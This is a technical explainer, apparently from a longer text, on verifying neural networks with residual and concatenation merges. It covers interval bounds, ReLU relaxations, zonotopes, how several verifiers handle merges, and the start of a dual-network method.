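# Verifying neural networks whose layers merge several inputs: residual connections and concatenation

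## Networks that branch and merge, and what it means to verify them

Verifying a trained neural network means proving that no input in a given set can make it break a stated property. The set is usually infinite, so sampling cannot cover it. For example, it might contain every image that differs from one photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They used a standard gradient-based attack, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, to look for a change to an image of an eight that would make the network misclassify it. Each pixel could change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network still classified the worst image from the attack as an eight, but an exhaustive search found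 another image within the same limit that it classified as a two.

A proof needs a property that can be stated mathematically. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) points out that nobody has a mathematical definition of a cat in an image, so we cannot prove that a network recognises cats correctly. We can state narrower properties. One such property, for a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders, requires the network's score for "do nothing" to stay below a fixed threshold when the aircraft is fast and the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away. For image networks, the usual property is robustness, which means that small changes to the input do not change the answer.

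### Layers and the computation graph

A layer takes a vector x (a list of numbers) and computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants, both fixed by training. It then applies an activation function to each entry of the result. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a very common choice. It replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Each entry, with its weights and ReLU, is one unit of the layer.

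Image networks mostly use convolutional layers. A small grid of weights, the kernel, slides over the image and produces one number at each position, and these numbers form a new image. A layer applies many kernels and outputs a stack of such images, called channels. Bollig (2026) notes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that a convolution is multiplication by a matrix in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat. A verifier can therefore treat it like any other linear step. Verification is hard because of the nonlinear steps, which are the ReLUs and max pooling. Max pooling shrinks an image by keeping only the largest number in each small block.

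Bollig defines a network as a sequence of layers in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. Gowal and colleagues do the same "for clarity of presentation", and write z_k = h_k(z_{k−1}) for layer k. This notation cannot describe a layer that takes input from two earlier layers.

Albarghouthi defines a network more broadly, as a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of operations joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each operation computes its output from the outputs of the operations whose arrows point to it, and a program may run the operations in any order that puts each one after those it depends on. In deep-learning software, this graph is called the computation graph. A layer's predecessors are the layers whose outputs it takes directly as input. A merge layer has at least two predecessors and either adds their outputs or concatenates them, joining them into one longer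 vector or one taller stack of channels. A skip connection carries an output past one or more layers to a later merge layer.

The mathematics did not require early verifiers to exclude networks that branch and merge. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, already worked with arbitrary acyclic graphs and remarked that his techniques did not require a layered network. His method writes a separate set of constraints for each node, and a node with inputs from two places has more terms in its constraints.

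### Three designs with merge layers

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the residual block in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* to address a difficulty in training deeper networks. They trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The 34-layer network had a higher error, 28.54% against 27.94%, and also did worse on its own training data. It could in principle have matched the 18-layer network by copying its layers and having the rest pass their input through unchanged, but training evidently had trouble finding such a solution.

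Their remedy was to make doing nothing easy. A residual block computes

y = x + F(x),

where F is a small stack of layers, usually two or three, and a skip connection carries x past them to the addition. If the best mapping is close to the identity, training only has to push the weights in F towards zero. The skip connection adds no parameters, and with it the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%. Addition requires x and F(x) to have the same size. Where they differ, the block either pads x with zeros or multiplies it by a matrix first. In the original design a further ReLU follows the addition. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) still explains the block in these terms, as a way to learn the difference between the wanted mapping and the identity.

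A residual block small enough to check by hand takes a single number x between −1 and 1 and outputs y = x + F(x), where F(x) = −ReLU(x). When x is negative, ReLU(x) = 0, so y = x. Otherwise, ReLU(x) = x, so y = 0. The exact range of y is therefore −1 to 0.

DenseNets merge by concatenation. In the design that Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, introduced, layer ℓ reads the outputs of all earlier layers in its block at once:

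x_ℓ = H_ℓ([x_0, x_1, …, x_{ℓ−1}]),

where the square brackets stand for concatenation and H_ℓ is typically a normalisation step, a ReLU and a convolution. A chain of L layers has L connections, while this pattern has L(L + 1)/2, or 15 for five layers. Huang and colleagues preferred concatenation because they suspected that summing features "may impede the information flow". The price is that the inputs grow. If a block starts with k_0 channels and every layer contributes k more, layer ℓ reads k_0 + k(ℓ − 1) of them; with 16 channels at the start and k = 12, the tenth layer reads 124. Concatenating channels also requires images of equal height and width, so DenseNets consist of several dense blocks with shrinking steps in between. The layers themselves can be very narrow. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a DenseNet with 0.8 million parameters had an error of 4.51%,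 and a residual network of 1,001 layers with 10.2 million parameters had 4.62%.

*U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) addresses a different task, segmentation, which assigns a class such as "cell" or "background" to every pixel of an image. This requires both a wide view of the scene and exact positions. The first half of the network, the encoder, repeats two 3×3 convolutions with ReLUs followed by a max pooling that halves the height and width, and it doubles the number of channels each time. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the image again step by step. Enlarging the image cannot restore the detail that pooling discarded, so at each step the decoder concatenates its own channels with the encoder's channels at the same resolution, and two more convolutions combine them. In the original design, the convolutions trim the border of the image, so the encoder's channels must be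 cropped to fit. A last 1×1 convolution turns the 64 channels at each pixel into one score per class. The network has 23 convolutional layers. Medical imaging still uses the design; for example, *An Uncertainty-Aware Loss Function Incorporating Fuzzy Logic* (2026) applies it to MRI scans of the brain.

### The property to prove

Let f be the network, X a set of inputs, and h a function that turns the network's output into a single number. The verification problem is to show that

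h(f(x)) > 0 for every x in X.

Albarghouthi calls the condition on the input the precondition and the condition on the output the postcondition. A counterexample is an x in X for which h(f(x)) is zero or negative. Verification can also be treated as a minimisation problem, since the property holds if the smallest value of h(f(x)) over X is positive. In practice a verifier seldom needs the exact minimum, because any positive lower bound on it proves the property.

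Take a classifier with scores f_1(x), …, f_K(x), one for each class, whose answer is the class with the highest score. (Many networks end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, but this keeps their order and a verifier can ignore it.) Suppose x_0 is a test image of class t. The set X holds every image whose pixels each differ from those of x_0 by at most ε, the perturbation radius. Robustness then means that for every other class j,

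f_t(x) − f_j(x) > 0 for every x in X.

With ten classes, there are nine inequalities, each with its own h. Typical radii are small. For example, a radius of 8/255 allows each pixel to change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

For a segmentation network, the same inequality applies at each pixel. Let a_k(p) be the score of class k at pixel p, and let t be the correct class for p. The pixel is robust if a_t(p) − a_k(p) > 0 for every other class k and every image in X. The changes to the image may fall anywhere, not just at p. Even with only two classes, verifying a 512 × 512 output means checking 262,144 such inequalities for one input image.

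A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A proof can be trusted only if the verifier is sound, but many useful tools are incomplete. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, describe the two usual kinds of method. Fast methods replace each layer with a simpler over-estimate of its possible outputs. If the over-estimate is too coarse, they return "unknown" even when the property is true. Complete methods search through cases until they have an answer, often using a fast method to discard cases early.

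Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, and Sälzer and Lange (2021) proved in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that this holds even for networks with just one layer. Their proof also shows that the difficulty lies in determining which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once these are fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program (a system of linear inequalities), which can be solved in polynomial time. But n undecided ReLUs allow up to 2^n on/off patterns.

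To compare methods across a test set, researchers report verified accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a given ε. The remainder is the verified error. Both figures depend on the verifier as well as the network. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, fell back on a simpler linear program when time ran out, and counted the image as attackable if that failed too. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they reported a verified error of 67.96%, or a verified accuracy of 32.04%. The true share of robust images may be higher, since the verifier may have failed to prove robustness for some images that are robust.

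### Passing intervals through the network

Interval bound propagation is the sound method that needs the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each unit, layer by layer from the input. At a linear step, the lower bound of the output uses the lower bounds of inputs with positive weights and the upper bounds of inputs with negative weights. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both bounds gives the bounds on its output.

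As an example, let x_1 and x_2 each lie between −1 and 1, and consider two units with inputs

z_1 = x_1 − 2x_2 + 1 and z_2 = x_1 + x_2 + 3.

The smallest value of z_1 is −1 − 2 + 1 = −2 and the largest is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The bounds for z_2 are 1 and 5. Gowal and colleagues do the same arithmetic with midpoints and radii, which is faster on large matrices. They pass the midpoint through the layer as usual and multiply the radius by the absolute values of the weights. Here z_1 has midpoint 1 and radius 1 + 2 = 3, which again gives −2 to 4. After the ReLUs, the first unit's output a_1 lies between 0 and 4, and the second unit's output a_2 lies between 1 and 5.

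Now let the network output y = a_1 − a_2. The interval for y runs from 0 − 5 = −5 to 4 − 1 = 3. The lower bound is exact, since y = −5 at x_1 = x_2 = 1, but the true maximum of y is 1, not 3. Reaching 3 would require a_1 = 4, which needs x_1 = 1, and a_2 = 1, which needs x_1 = −1. The intervals do not capture that a_1 and a_2 depend on the same inputs, and the resulting looseness is called dependency loss. Interval bound propagation therefore cannot prove the property y < 2, even though it is true.

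The method is sound, incomplete and very fast, taking about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. This speed allowed Gowal and colleagues to compute the bounds at every training step and penalise the network for poor ones. Training in this way makes the interval bounds fairly tight, whereas for an arbitrary network they are often useless. They also tightened the final bounds somewhat by folding h into the last linear layer, so that the verifier bounds the difference between two class scores as one linear expression instead of bounding each score separately and subtracting. They trained a wide residual network this way on a reduced version of ImageNet and reached a verified error of 93.87% at ε = 1/255, compared with 99.9% for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

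### Replacing a ReLU by straight lines

In the example, the input z_2 is at least 1 everywhere in the set, so its ReLU always passes it through unchanged. A ReLU whose input is never positive always gives zero. Both kinds are stable, and the verifier can treat them exactly, as linear functions. The input z_1 can be negative or positive, so its ReLU is unstable, and only unstable ReLUs need approximation.

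A linear relaxation replaces such a unit by straight lines above and below it. Suppose the input x of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The graph of ReLU starts at the point (l, 0), runs flat to the origin and then climbs to (u, u). It bends only upwards, so the straight line between its two end points lies on or above it everywhere in between. That line has slope u/(u − l) and passes through (l, 0), which gives the upper bound

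ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

For every x, ReLU(x) ≥ 0 and ReLU(x) ≥ x. Together with the upper bound on ReLU(x), these inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and no smaller convex region contains the graph. Ehlers described this relaxation in 2017 and passed the inequalities for all units to a linear programming solver.

Solvers of that kind are slow on large networks. Newer verifiers keep only one line above and one below. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) explains that this lets verifiers replace the solver with backward bound propagation, which rewrites a bound on the output in terms of earlier and earlier layers until only the input is left. The lower line is αx, with α anywhere between 0 and 1. It is always valid because αx is at most x when x is positive and at most 0 when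 x is negative. Setting α to 0 or 1 gives one of the two lower bounds in the triangle.

The choice of α affects how tight the final bound is. The region between the two lines has area u(u − l)/2 when α = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 when α = 1, so a simple rule is to take α = 1 when u is larger than −l and α = 0 otherwise. DeepPoly, a widely used verifier, uses this rule. α-CROWN, a later verifier, adjusts the α values of all unstable units by gradient descent to improve the bound on the output, which is slower but usually gives a tighter bound. On the interval from −1 to 1, the upper line is (x + 1)/2 and the area is 1 for every α, so comparing areas doesn't help choose α.

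Applied to the two-unit example, the relaxation proves what the intervals could not. With l = −2 and u = 4, the upper line for the first unit is a_1 ≤ (2/3)(z_1 + 2). The second unit is stable, so a_2 = z_2 exactly. Writing both in terms of the inputs gives

y ≤ (2/3)(x_1 − 2x_2 + 3) − (x_1 + x_2 + 3) = −(1/3)x_1 − (7/3)x_2 − 1.

The right-hand side is largest at x_1 = x_2 = −1, where it equals 5/3. This bound is still loose, since the true maximum is 1, but it is below 2 and therefore proves the property y < 2. The bound is tighter now because the contributions of both units have been combined, so x_1 and x_2 each appear only once.

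All of this requires the bounds l and u, which determine whether a unit counts as unstable and fix the slope and position of its upper line. If the verifier had only the looser bounds −6 and 6 for z_1, the line would be (z_1 + 6)/2, the bound on y would rise to 3, and the proof would fail. Bounds that are too narrow are worse because they make the verifier unsound. With −2 and 2, the line would be (z_1 + 2)/2, which gives only 3 at z_1 = 4, where the unit outputs 4.

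A verifier has to bound the input of every unstable ReLU before it can relax that ReLU. It has to work through the network in order, because the bounds for one layer depend on the relaxations of the layers before it. Ehlers computed initial bounds with interval arithmetic and then tightened them with the linear program. Kern and colleagues describe the more common practice of repeating the backward pass for each layer in turn, which takes an amount of computation that grows with the square of the number of layers. In a residual block of the original design, a ReLU follows the addition, so the verifier needs bounds on the sum x + F(x) before it can continue.

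## Why a layer-by-layer verifier fails or loses precision at a merge

A verifier written for a chain of layers has three problems where two branches merge. Its data structure may not allow a layer to have two predecessors. Even if it can represent the merge, it may compute loose bounds because it treats the branches as independent when both depend on the same input. It also has to keep the output of the branch it computes first in memory until the other is ready.

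### Networks stored as lists

A program that follows Bollig's definition of a network as a sequence of layers needs only one set of bounds at a time. It computes each layer's bounds from the previous layer's bounds, then overwrites the previous ones. When it reaches the addition in x + F(x), it has bounds on F(x), but it overwrote the bounds on x several layers earlier.

Several early verifiers had limits of this kind. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) compared its verifier, DeepZ, with Fast-Lin, which accepted only fully connected ReLU networks, and AI2, which also accepted convolutional networks.

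New tools often start with a layer-by-layer design. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureCROWN, which lets the owner of a network and the owner of an input compute a robustness bound together without showing each other their data. It uses backward bound propagation, in which each step passes a matrix of coefficients to the single layer before. SecureCROWN currently handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and Song and colleagues discuss residual connections as an extension.

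The cryptography lets the parties add secret values without exchanging messages. Each party holds one of two random-looking numbers that add up to the secret value, so to add two secret values, each party adds its own parts. But the program would still have to follow skip connections and merge the bounds that arrive from several branches. For a residual network of realistic size, convolutions would be a bigger obstacle than the merges. Song and colleagues estimate that a direct extension to ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, would involve matrices of up to 65,536 × 65,536 and terabytes of communication.

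The yearly competition for verifiers shows the same gap. The developers of nnenum report that they added "some support for residual connections" that year (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The developers of Bright list support for only fully connected and convolutional networks, although they entered it in three benchmarks that include residual networks.

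A chain can imitate a skip connection. Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), two extra units can carry a number of either sign through a layer of ReLUs. Bollig gives a small chain that computes the larger of two numbers as ReLU(x_1 − x_2) + x_2. Its hidden units are ReLU(x_1 − x_2), ReLU(x_2) and ReLU(−x_2), and the last two only carry x_2 to the output.

This rewriting is exact, but it gives the verifier more ReLUs to approximate. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes this problem in max pooling. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA, replaces each max pooling layer with convolutions and ReLUs. An earlier tool did this with the three-ReLU formula, but PyRAT sends x_2 along a skip connection to an addition layer. This makes the convolution a third smaller and avoids the approximation errors of the two extra ReLUs.

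PyRAT can do this because it stores the network as a directed graph. It processes the layers in the order the network runs them, and at an addition layer it looks up the results of both predecessors. PyRAT can therefore represent the merge, but the bounds it computes at the addition may still be loose.

### Adding two intervals that depend on the same input

Lemesle and colleagues illustrate dependency loss with the expression x − x. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives the range −2 to 2, although the answer is always zero. A residual addition has the same structure, since the skip connection adds x to F(x), which also depends on x.

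Take the block from the previous section, y = x − ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1. The interval for ReLU(x) is 0 to 1, so the interval for −ReLU(x) is −1 to 0. Adding the interval for x gives

−1 − 1 = −2 and 1 + 0 = 1.

The exact range is −1 to 0, so the interval is three times as wide as it should be. For y to reach −2, x would have to be −1 in the skip connection and 1 in the other branch. For y to reach 1, x would have to be 1 in the skip connection and at most 0 in the other branch. A verifier using these bounds could not prove that y < 0.5, even though y is never positive.

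The loss of precision grows with each block. A second copy of the block doesn't change the exact range, because its inputs all lie between −1 and 0 and it outputs them unchanged. But interval analysis gives −3 to 1 after two blocks and −(n + 1) to 1 after n, which is −11 to 1 after ten.

The interval for a sum x + F(x) is as wide as the intervals for x and F(x) combined, so it is never narrower than the interval for x, even if F(x) cancels most of the variation in x. A layer with small weights can narrow the intervals in a chain, but a residual block of this kind can narrow them only in a step after the addition, such as a ReLU.

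### Concatenation

Joining two vectors loses nothing by itself. If the verifier has bounds on a and on b, the bounds on the joined vector [a; b] are the same numbers placed one after the other. The loss appears at the next linear layer. Its weight matrix W has some columns that multiply a and others that multiply b. Calling these two parts W_a and W_b, we have

W[a; b] = W_a a + W_b b.

The right-hand side adds two branches, so it has the same dependency loss as a residual block. For example, if a = x and b = ReLU(x), a layer with weights 1 and −1 computes x − ReLU(x), and interval arithmetic again gives −2 to 1. A convolution over concatenated channels splits in the same way, applying some of its weights to the channels from one branch and the rest to those from the other.

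Ignoring the dependencies between branches loses precision only at a step that mixes entries from different branches. In a DenseNet, a normalisation step and a ReLU come between the concatenation and the next convolution. Both treat each entry separately, so this loss first appears at the convolution.

An addition is also equivalent to a concatenation followed by a linear layer, since a + b = [I I][a; b], where I is the identity matrix. So a verifier that handles concatenation and linear layers correctly can handle residual additions too. The tightness of its bounds depends on what it records about the relation between a and b.

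### Zonotopes

A zonotope records part of that relation. It describes each value in the network as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols:

z_i = c_i + g_i1 e_1 + g_i2 e_2 + … + g_im e_m.

Each symbol e_j can take any value from −1 to 1, and all the z_i share the same symbols. Each z_i ranges from c_i − r to c_i + r, where r is the sum of the absolute values of its weights g_ij, also called generators. To describe all images within ε of a given photograph, the verifier uses the photograph's pixel values as centres and gives each pixel its own symbol with weight ε.

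Albarghouthi traces the use of zonotopes in verification to a 2005 paper by Girard on systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, and credits Gehr and colleagues with first applying them to neural networks in 2018. A linear layer needs no approximation, because it only multiplies and adds the centres and weights. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), this also preserves each value's dependence on the original symbols.

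At an unstable ReLU the verifier has to approximate. Let the input x lie between l and u, with l < 0 < u. DeepZ encloses the graph of ReLU in a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two sides of slope λ. If λ is at most u/(u − l), the smallest such parallelogram has area (1 − λ)u(u − l), which falls as λ grows. If λ is larger than that, the area is −λl(u − l), which rises with λ. The best slope is therefore λ = u/(u − l), the same as that of the upper line in the triangle relaxation. The lower side passes through the origin. The approximation is

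ReLU(x) = λx + μ + μe_new, with μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

where e_new is a new noise symbol for the position between the two sloping sides. PyRAT uses the same formula.

In the running example, the skip connection carries x = e_1. With l = −1 and u = 1, the formula gives λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, so

ReLU(x) = 0.5e_1 + 0.25 + 0.25e_2.

Subtracting this from e_1 gives

y = 0.5e_1 − 0.25 − 0.25e_2.

The weights add up to 0.75 in absolute value, so y lies between −1 and 0.5. The lower bound is now exact, and the upper bound has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The bounds improve because the symbol e_1 appears in both branches, with weights 1 and −0.5, and partly cancels.

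The cancellation disappears if the verifier treats the two branches as independent sets. It then in effect gives the second branch its own symbols, e_1′ and e_2′, and obtains

y = e_1 − 0.5e_1′ − 0.25 − 0.25e_2′.

The weights now add up to 1.75, and y lies between −2 and 1.5. This range is wider than the one from interval arithmetic, because the parallelogram lets ReLU(x) fall as low as −0.5, while interval arithmetic keeps it at zero or above. By default, PyRAT computes intervals alongside its zonotopes and can intersect the two, which would narrow the range to −2 to 1.

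With shared symbols, the bounds improve as blocks are stacked. After the first block, the input to the next ReLU lies between −1 and 0.5, and applying the formula again gives −1 to 1/3. After n blocks, the range is −1 to 1/(n + 1). After ten blocks, the zonotope's upper bound is 1/11 and its lower bound is still exact, while the interval has widened to [−11, 1].

Zonotopes also reduce dependency loss in chains. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, measured this on six fully connected networks. With input intervals of width 0.02, plain interval arithmetic gave output intervals averaging 210 in width. Affine forms, the expressions that make up a zonotope, gave widths about 108 times smaller. With input intervals five times as wide, the factor fell to about 6, because wider inputs make more ReLUs unstable and each unstable ReLU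 adds an approximation error. These networks have no skip connections, so the figures don't show how much precision zonotopes gain at a merge.

The last approximation error in the running example comes from the ReLU, not from the addition. The upper bound of 0.5 corresponds to x = 1 and ReLU(x) = 0.5, a pair that the parallelogram allows but the function does not. Lemesle and colleagues can remove such pairs by adding linear constraints to the zonotope. If r stands for the output of the ReLU, the constraints are r ≥ x and r ≥ 0. (Star sets, another representation, also combine symbols with linear constraints.)

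To find an upper bound under these constraints, PyRAT adds non-negative multiples of r − x and r to the expression being bounded and takes the maximum over all values of the symbols. Both r − x and r are non-negative for every real input, so adding these multiples cannot lower the expression, and any choice of them gives a valid bound. PyRAT searches for good multiples using gradient methods. Here the expression is y = x − r, and adding r − x once gives zero for all values of the symbols. This proves y ≤ 0, so the range is now exact.

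### Matching the symbols of two branches

The verifier has to track which symbols the branches share. In the example, it stored x when there was only one symbol, and the ReLU in the other branch then created a second, so the list of weights for x has one entry and the list for ReLU(x) has two. To add them, the verifier extends the shorter list with a zero and writes x = 1·e_1 + 0·e_2. This does not change x, because x does not depend on the error of a ReLU in the other branch. In DeepZ, the ReLU step changes only the expression for the unit's output, so all other expressions implicitly have a weight of zero for the new symbol.

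When both branches contain unstable ReLUs, each creates its own symbols, and the verifier must keep them distinct. Suppose one branch computes ReLU(x_1) − x_1/2 and another computes ReLU(x_2) − x_2/2, with x_1 and x_2 both between −1 and 1. The formula gives 0.25 + 0.25e_3 for the first expression and 0.25 + 0.25e_4 for the second. The resulting range for their difference, −0.5 to 0.5, is exact. If the verifier had numbered both new symbols e_3, they would cancel, and it would wrongly conclude that the difference is always zero, when it is 0.5 at x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0.

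A verifier computes looser bounds if it treats a shared symbol as two separate ones, and it can become unsound if it treats two separate symbols as one. It can avoid both errors by giving every symbol a permanent identifier and matching identifiers before adding terms. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses shared identifiers this way for transformers, where terms with the same identifier can cancel when the network compares tokens.

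The literature contains two rules for adding zonotopes. *Matrix Zonotopic Attention* (2026) defines the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of a point from one set and a point from the other. This rule adds the centres and places the generator lists side by side, as [G_1, G_2]. It is the right operation for two sets that vary independently, but at a residual addition it gives the range of −2 to 1.5. Lemesle and colleagues define addition in PyRAT by adding the weights symbol by symbol, which gives −1 to 0.5.

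PyRAT also bounds the difference between two class scores directly, as Gowal and colleagues did, and shared symbols can cancel there too. Lemesle and colleagues give an example with outputs

y_0 = 3e_0 + 2e_1 − 2 and y_1 = e_0 + 2e_1.

The value of y_0 ranges from −7 to 3 and that of y_1 from −3 to 3, so the ranges alone cannot prove that y_0 ≤ y_1. The inequality does hold, because y_0 − y_1 = 2e_0 − 2, which is never positive.

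### Merges in DeepZ, PyRAT and CORA

Singh and colleagues list residual networks among those that DeepZ supports. They give no separate rule for merges, and the method works without one because all its expressions use the same set of symbols. Concatenation places the expressions side by side, and addition is a linear step, which zonotopes handle exactly.

Only one network in the experiments, Skip, has a merge, and it uses concatenation rather than residual addition. Skip classifies handwritten digits and has two branches, one with three convolutional layers and the other with two. Each branch ends in a fully connected layer with 200 outputs. The network joins these outputs into a vector of 400 numbers and passes them through a ReLU and another fully connected layer. It has 71,650 hidden units.

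At ε = 0.1, DeepZ proved 95% of the robustness properties that Singh and colleagues drew from the first 100 test images for the Skip network, taking 29 seconds on average. On two convolutional networks without a merge, it proved 97% at the same radius, taking 5 seconds for the network with 34,688 units and 133 seconds for the one with 88,500. The merge evidently did not ruin the bounds, and the two-point gap cannot be attributed to it because the networks also differ in other ways. Singh and colleagues trained all three networks with DiffAI, which uses the verifier's bounds during training. Networks trained this way are much easier to verify than ordinary ones.

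The same group later extended DiffAI to train two deeper networks, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100, with provable defences (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019, *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*). These networks contain repeated additions and concatenations. Users can adjust the trade-off between precision and computation by adding what the researchers call abstract layers.

PyRAT handles additions with the symbol-by-symbol rule. Lemesle and colleagues group concatenation with flattening and reshaping, as a layer that rearranges values without changing them. Both rules fit the analysis above. Concatenation keeps all the symbols, so the next linear layer can cancel them.

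CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, also uses zonotopes and propagates many of them at once on a graphics processor. Its developers entered it in two of the competition's image benchmarks, cifar100 and tinyimagenet, which Ladner and colleagues list as containing residual connections. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies CORA to language models and describes how it sends a zonotope of inputs through the network to obtain a set containing all possible outputs, then checks that set against the property. Neither description includes the rule for adding two branches. CORA must accept residual connections to run on these benchmarks, but its precision at an addition depends on whether it matches the two branches' symbols or stacks them.

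### Keeping early results until the merge

An ordinary run of a residual network also has to save x while it computes F(x). The block described in *Residual*, a documentation page for the neural-network library Penzai, saves its input and later adds it to the output of the inner layers. A verifier has to save more, because it needs a description of all the values x can take. Interval bound propagation stores two numbers for each unit, and a zonotope with m symbols stores m + 1.

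The difference is large even for small images. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so its zonotope starts with 3,072 symbols. A layer with 64 channels at the same resolution has 65,536 outputs. Intervals for these outputs take 131,072 numbers, while a zonotope with only the input symbols takes about 201 million, or 0.8 gigabytes at four bytes each. If a tenth of the units are unstable, their ReLUs create about 6,550 more symbols, and the next zonotope of this size is three times as large. (Early layers need less if the program skips zeros, because each output depends on only a few pixels.)

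In a chain, the verifier can discard each zonotope once it has computed the next. In a residual block, it must keep one extra zonotope for two or three layers. In a dense block, later layers take all the earlier outputs as input, so the verifier must keep the zonotopes for all of them until the block ends. A U-Net is harder still because its decoder uses the encoder's outputs in reverse order, so the verifier must keep the zonotope for the first, usually largest, output the longest.

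Verifiers reduce the number of symbols to limit memory and running time. The time for operations on a zonotope grows at least in proportion to the number of symbols times the number of values. When there are too many symbols, PyRAT can replace some of them with an over-estimate of their combined effect. This keeps the verifier sound but loses precision, and at a merge layer the loss depends on when this replacement happens.

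Suppose the verifier reduces the expression for ReLU(x) in the running example before the addition. It replaces 0.5e_1 + 0.25e_2 with 0.75e_3, which has the same range. The saved copy of x still uses e_1, so nothing cancels:

y = e_1 − 0.25 − 0.75e_3.

The range is again −2 to 1.5, as if the branches were independent. If the verifier adds the branches before reducing, it gets y = −0.25 + 0.75e_3, and the range stays at −1 to 0.5. Saving only the lower and upper bounds of x has the same effect as reducing before the addition, because intervals contain no symbols that could cancel when the branches are added.

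The verifier in *Out of the Shadows* (2025) splits the problem into smaller ones and saves memory by storing only the bounds of each sub-problem while it waits in a queue. It still uses zonotopes to propagate sets through the network.

Dropping symbols need not lose much precision if the verifier keeps the important ones. For each token, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* keeps a fixed number of generators with the largest weights and combines the rest into one remainder. On BERT-tiny, a very small language model, the share of properties proved stayed between 90% and 96.7% as this number varied from 32 to 1,024. For a merge layer, the weights in the saved branch matter too, because a symbol with a small weight in the current branch may have a large weight there, and dropping it removes a possible cancellation. The risk grows with the length of the skip connection, because the verifier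 may reduce the symbols many times before the branches meet.

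## Dual networks for residual classifiers (Wong and colleagues, 2018)

A verifier that propagates zonotopes forward must keep a description of a residual block's input x until the block's branches meet. A backward method starts at the output, so it reaches the addition before x. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, developed a backward method for networks without skip connections and used its bounds to train classifiers, an approach called certified training. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, extended the method to networks in which a layer can take input from any earlier layer.

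### Lower bounds from a dual problem

Let z_k be the vector of class scores, and let c be a vector with 1 for the correct class t, −1 for another class j and 0 elsewhere, so that cᵀz_k = f_t(x) − f_j(x). Wong and Kolter replace each unstable ReLU with the triangle relaxation and minimize cᵀz_k. The resulting linear program has variables for every unit, and training would require solving it for every image and every wrong class.

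Duality gives a lower bound without solving the program. Suppose we want to minimise p + q, where p and q are at least 0 and p + 2q = 4. We drop the equation and instead add a charge of ν(4 − p − 2q), where ν is a price we choose. The charge is zero whenever the equation holds, so the new minimum cannot be higher than the original one. The expression is now

(1 − ν)p + (1 − 2ν)q + 4ν.

For any ν between 0 and 0.5, its smallest value is 4ν. Setting ν to 0.25 proves that p + q is at least 1, and setting ν to 0.5 proves that p + q is at least 2, which is the true minimum. The dual problem is to find the multipliers, such as ν, that give the highest bound. A verifier can stop searching at any point, because every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. PyRAT's search for multiples of r − x and r works on the same principle.

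Wong and Kolter showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network, which they call the dual network, produces suitable values for the dual variables. The pass resembles backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in ordinary training.

### Grouping terms by the layer that sends them

Wong and colleagues write a network with skip connections as

z_1 = x and z_i = Σ_{j<i} f_ij(z_j) for i = 2, …, k.

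The function f_ij describes what layer i receives from layer j, and it is zero for most pairs. In a residual block, the merge layer receives the output of F from one layer and an unchanged copy of x from another. The formula also covers concatenation, because [a; b] is the sum of a with zeros below it and b with zeros above it.

Each layer now has an equation, and each equation gets a vector of prices ν_i. The expression to minimise becomes

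cᵀz_k + Σ_{i≥2} ν_iᵀ(z_i − Σ_{j<i} f_ij(z_j)).

In a chain, each equation links only two neighbouring layers. The verifier can replace each equation with its conjugate, f*(y) = max_x (yᵀx − f(x)), which is the largest gap between the linear function yᵀx and f(x). With skip connections, z_j may feed two equations. Minimising over each equation separately would let z_j take different values in the two equations, which is again dependency loss.

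Lemma 1 of the 2018 paper avoids this by changing the order of the double sum. The sum above collects terms by the layer that receives a signal. Wong and colleagues collect them by the layer that sends it, so that everything involving z_i is in one group:

ν_iᵀz_i − Σ_{j>i} ν_jᵀf_ji(z_i).

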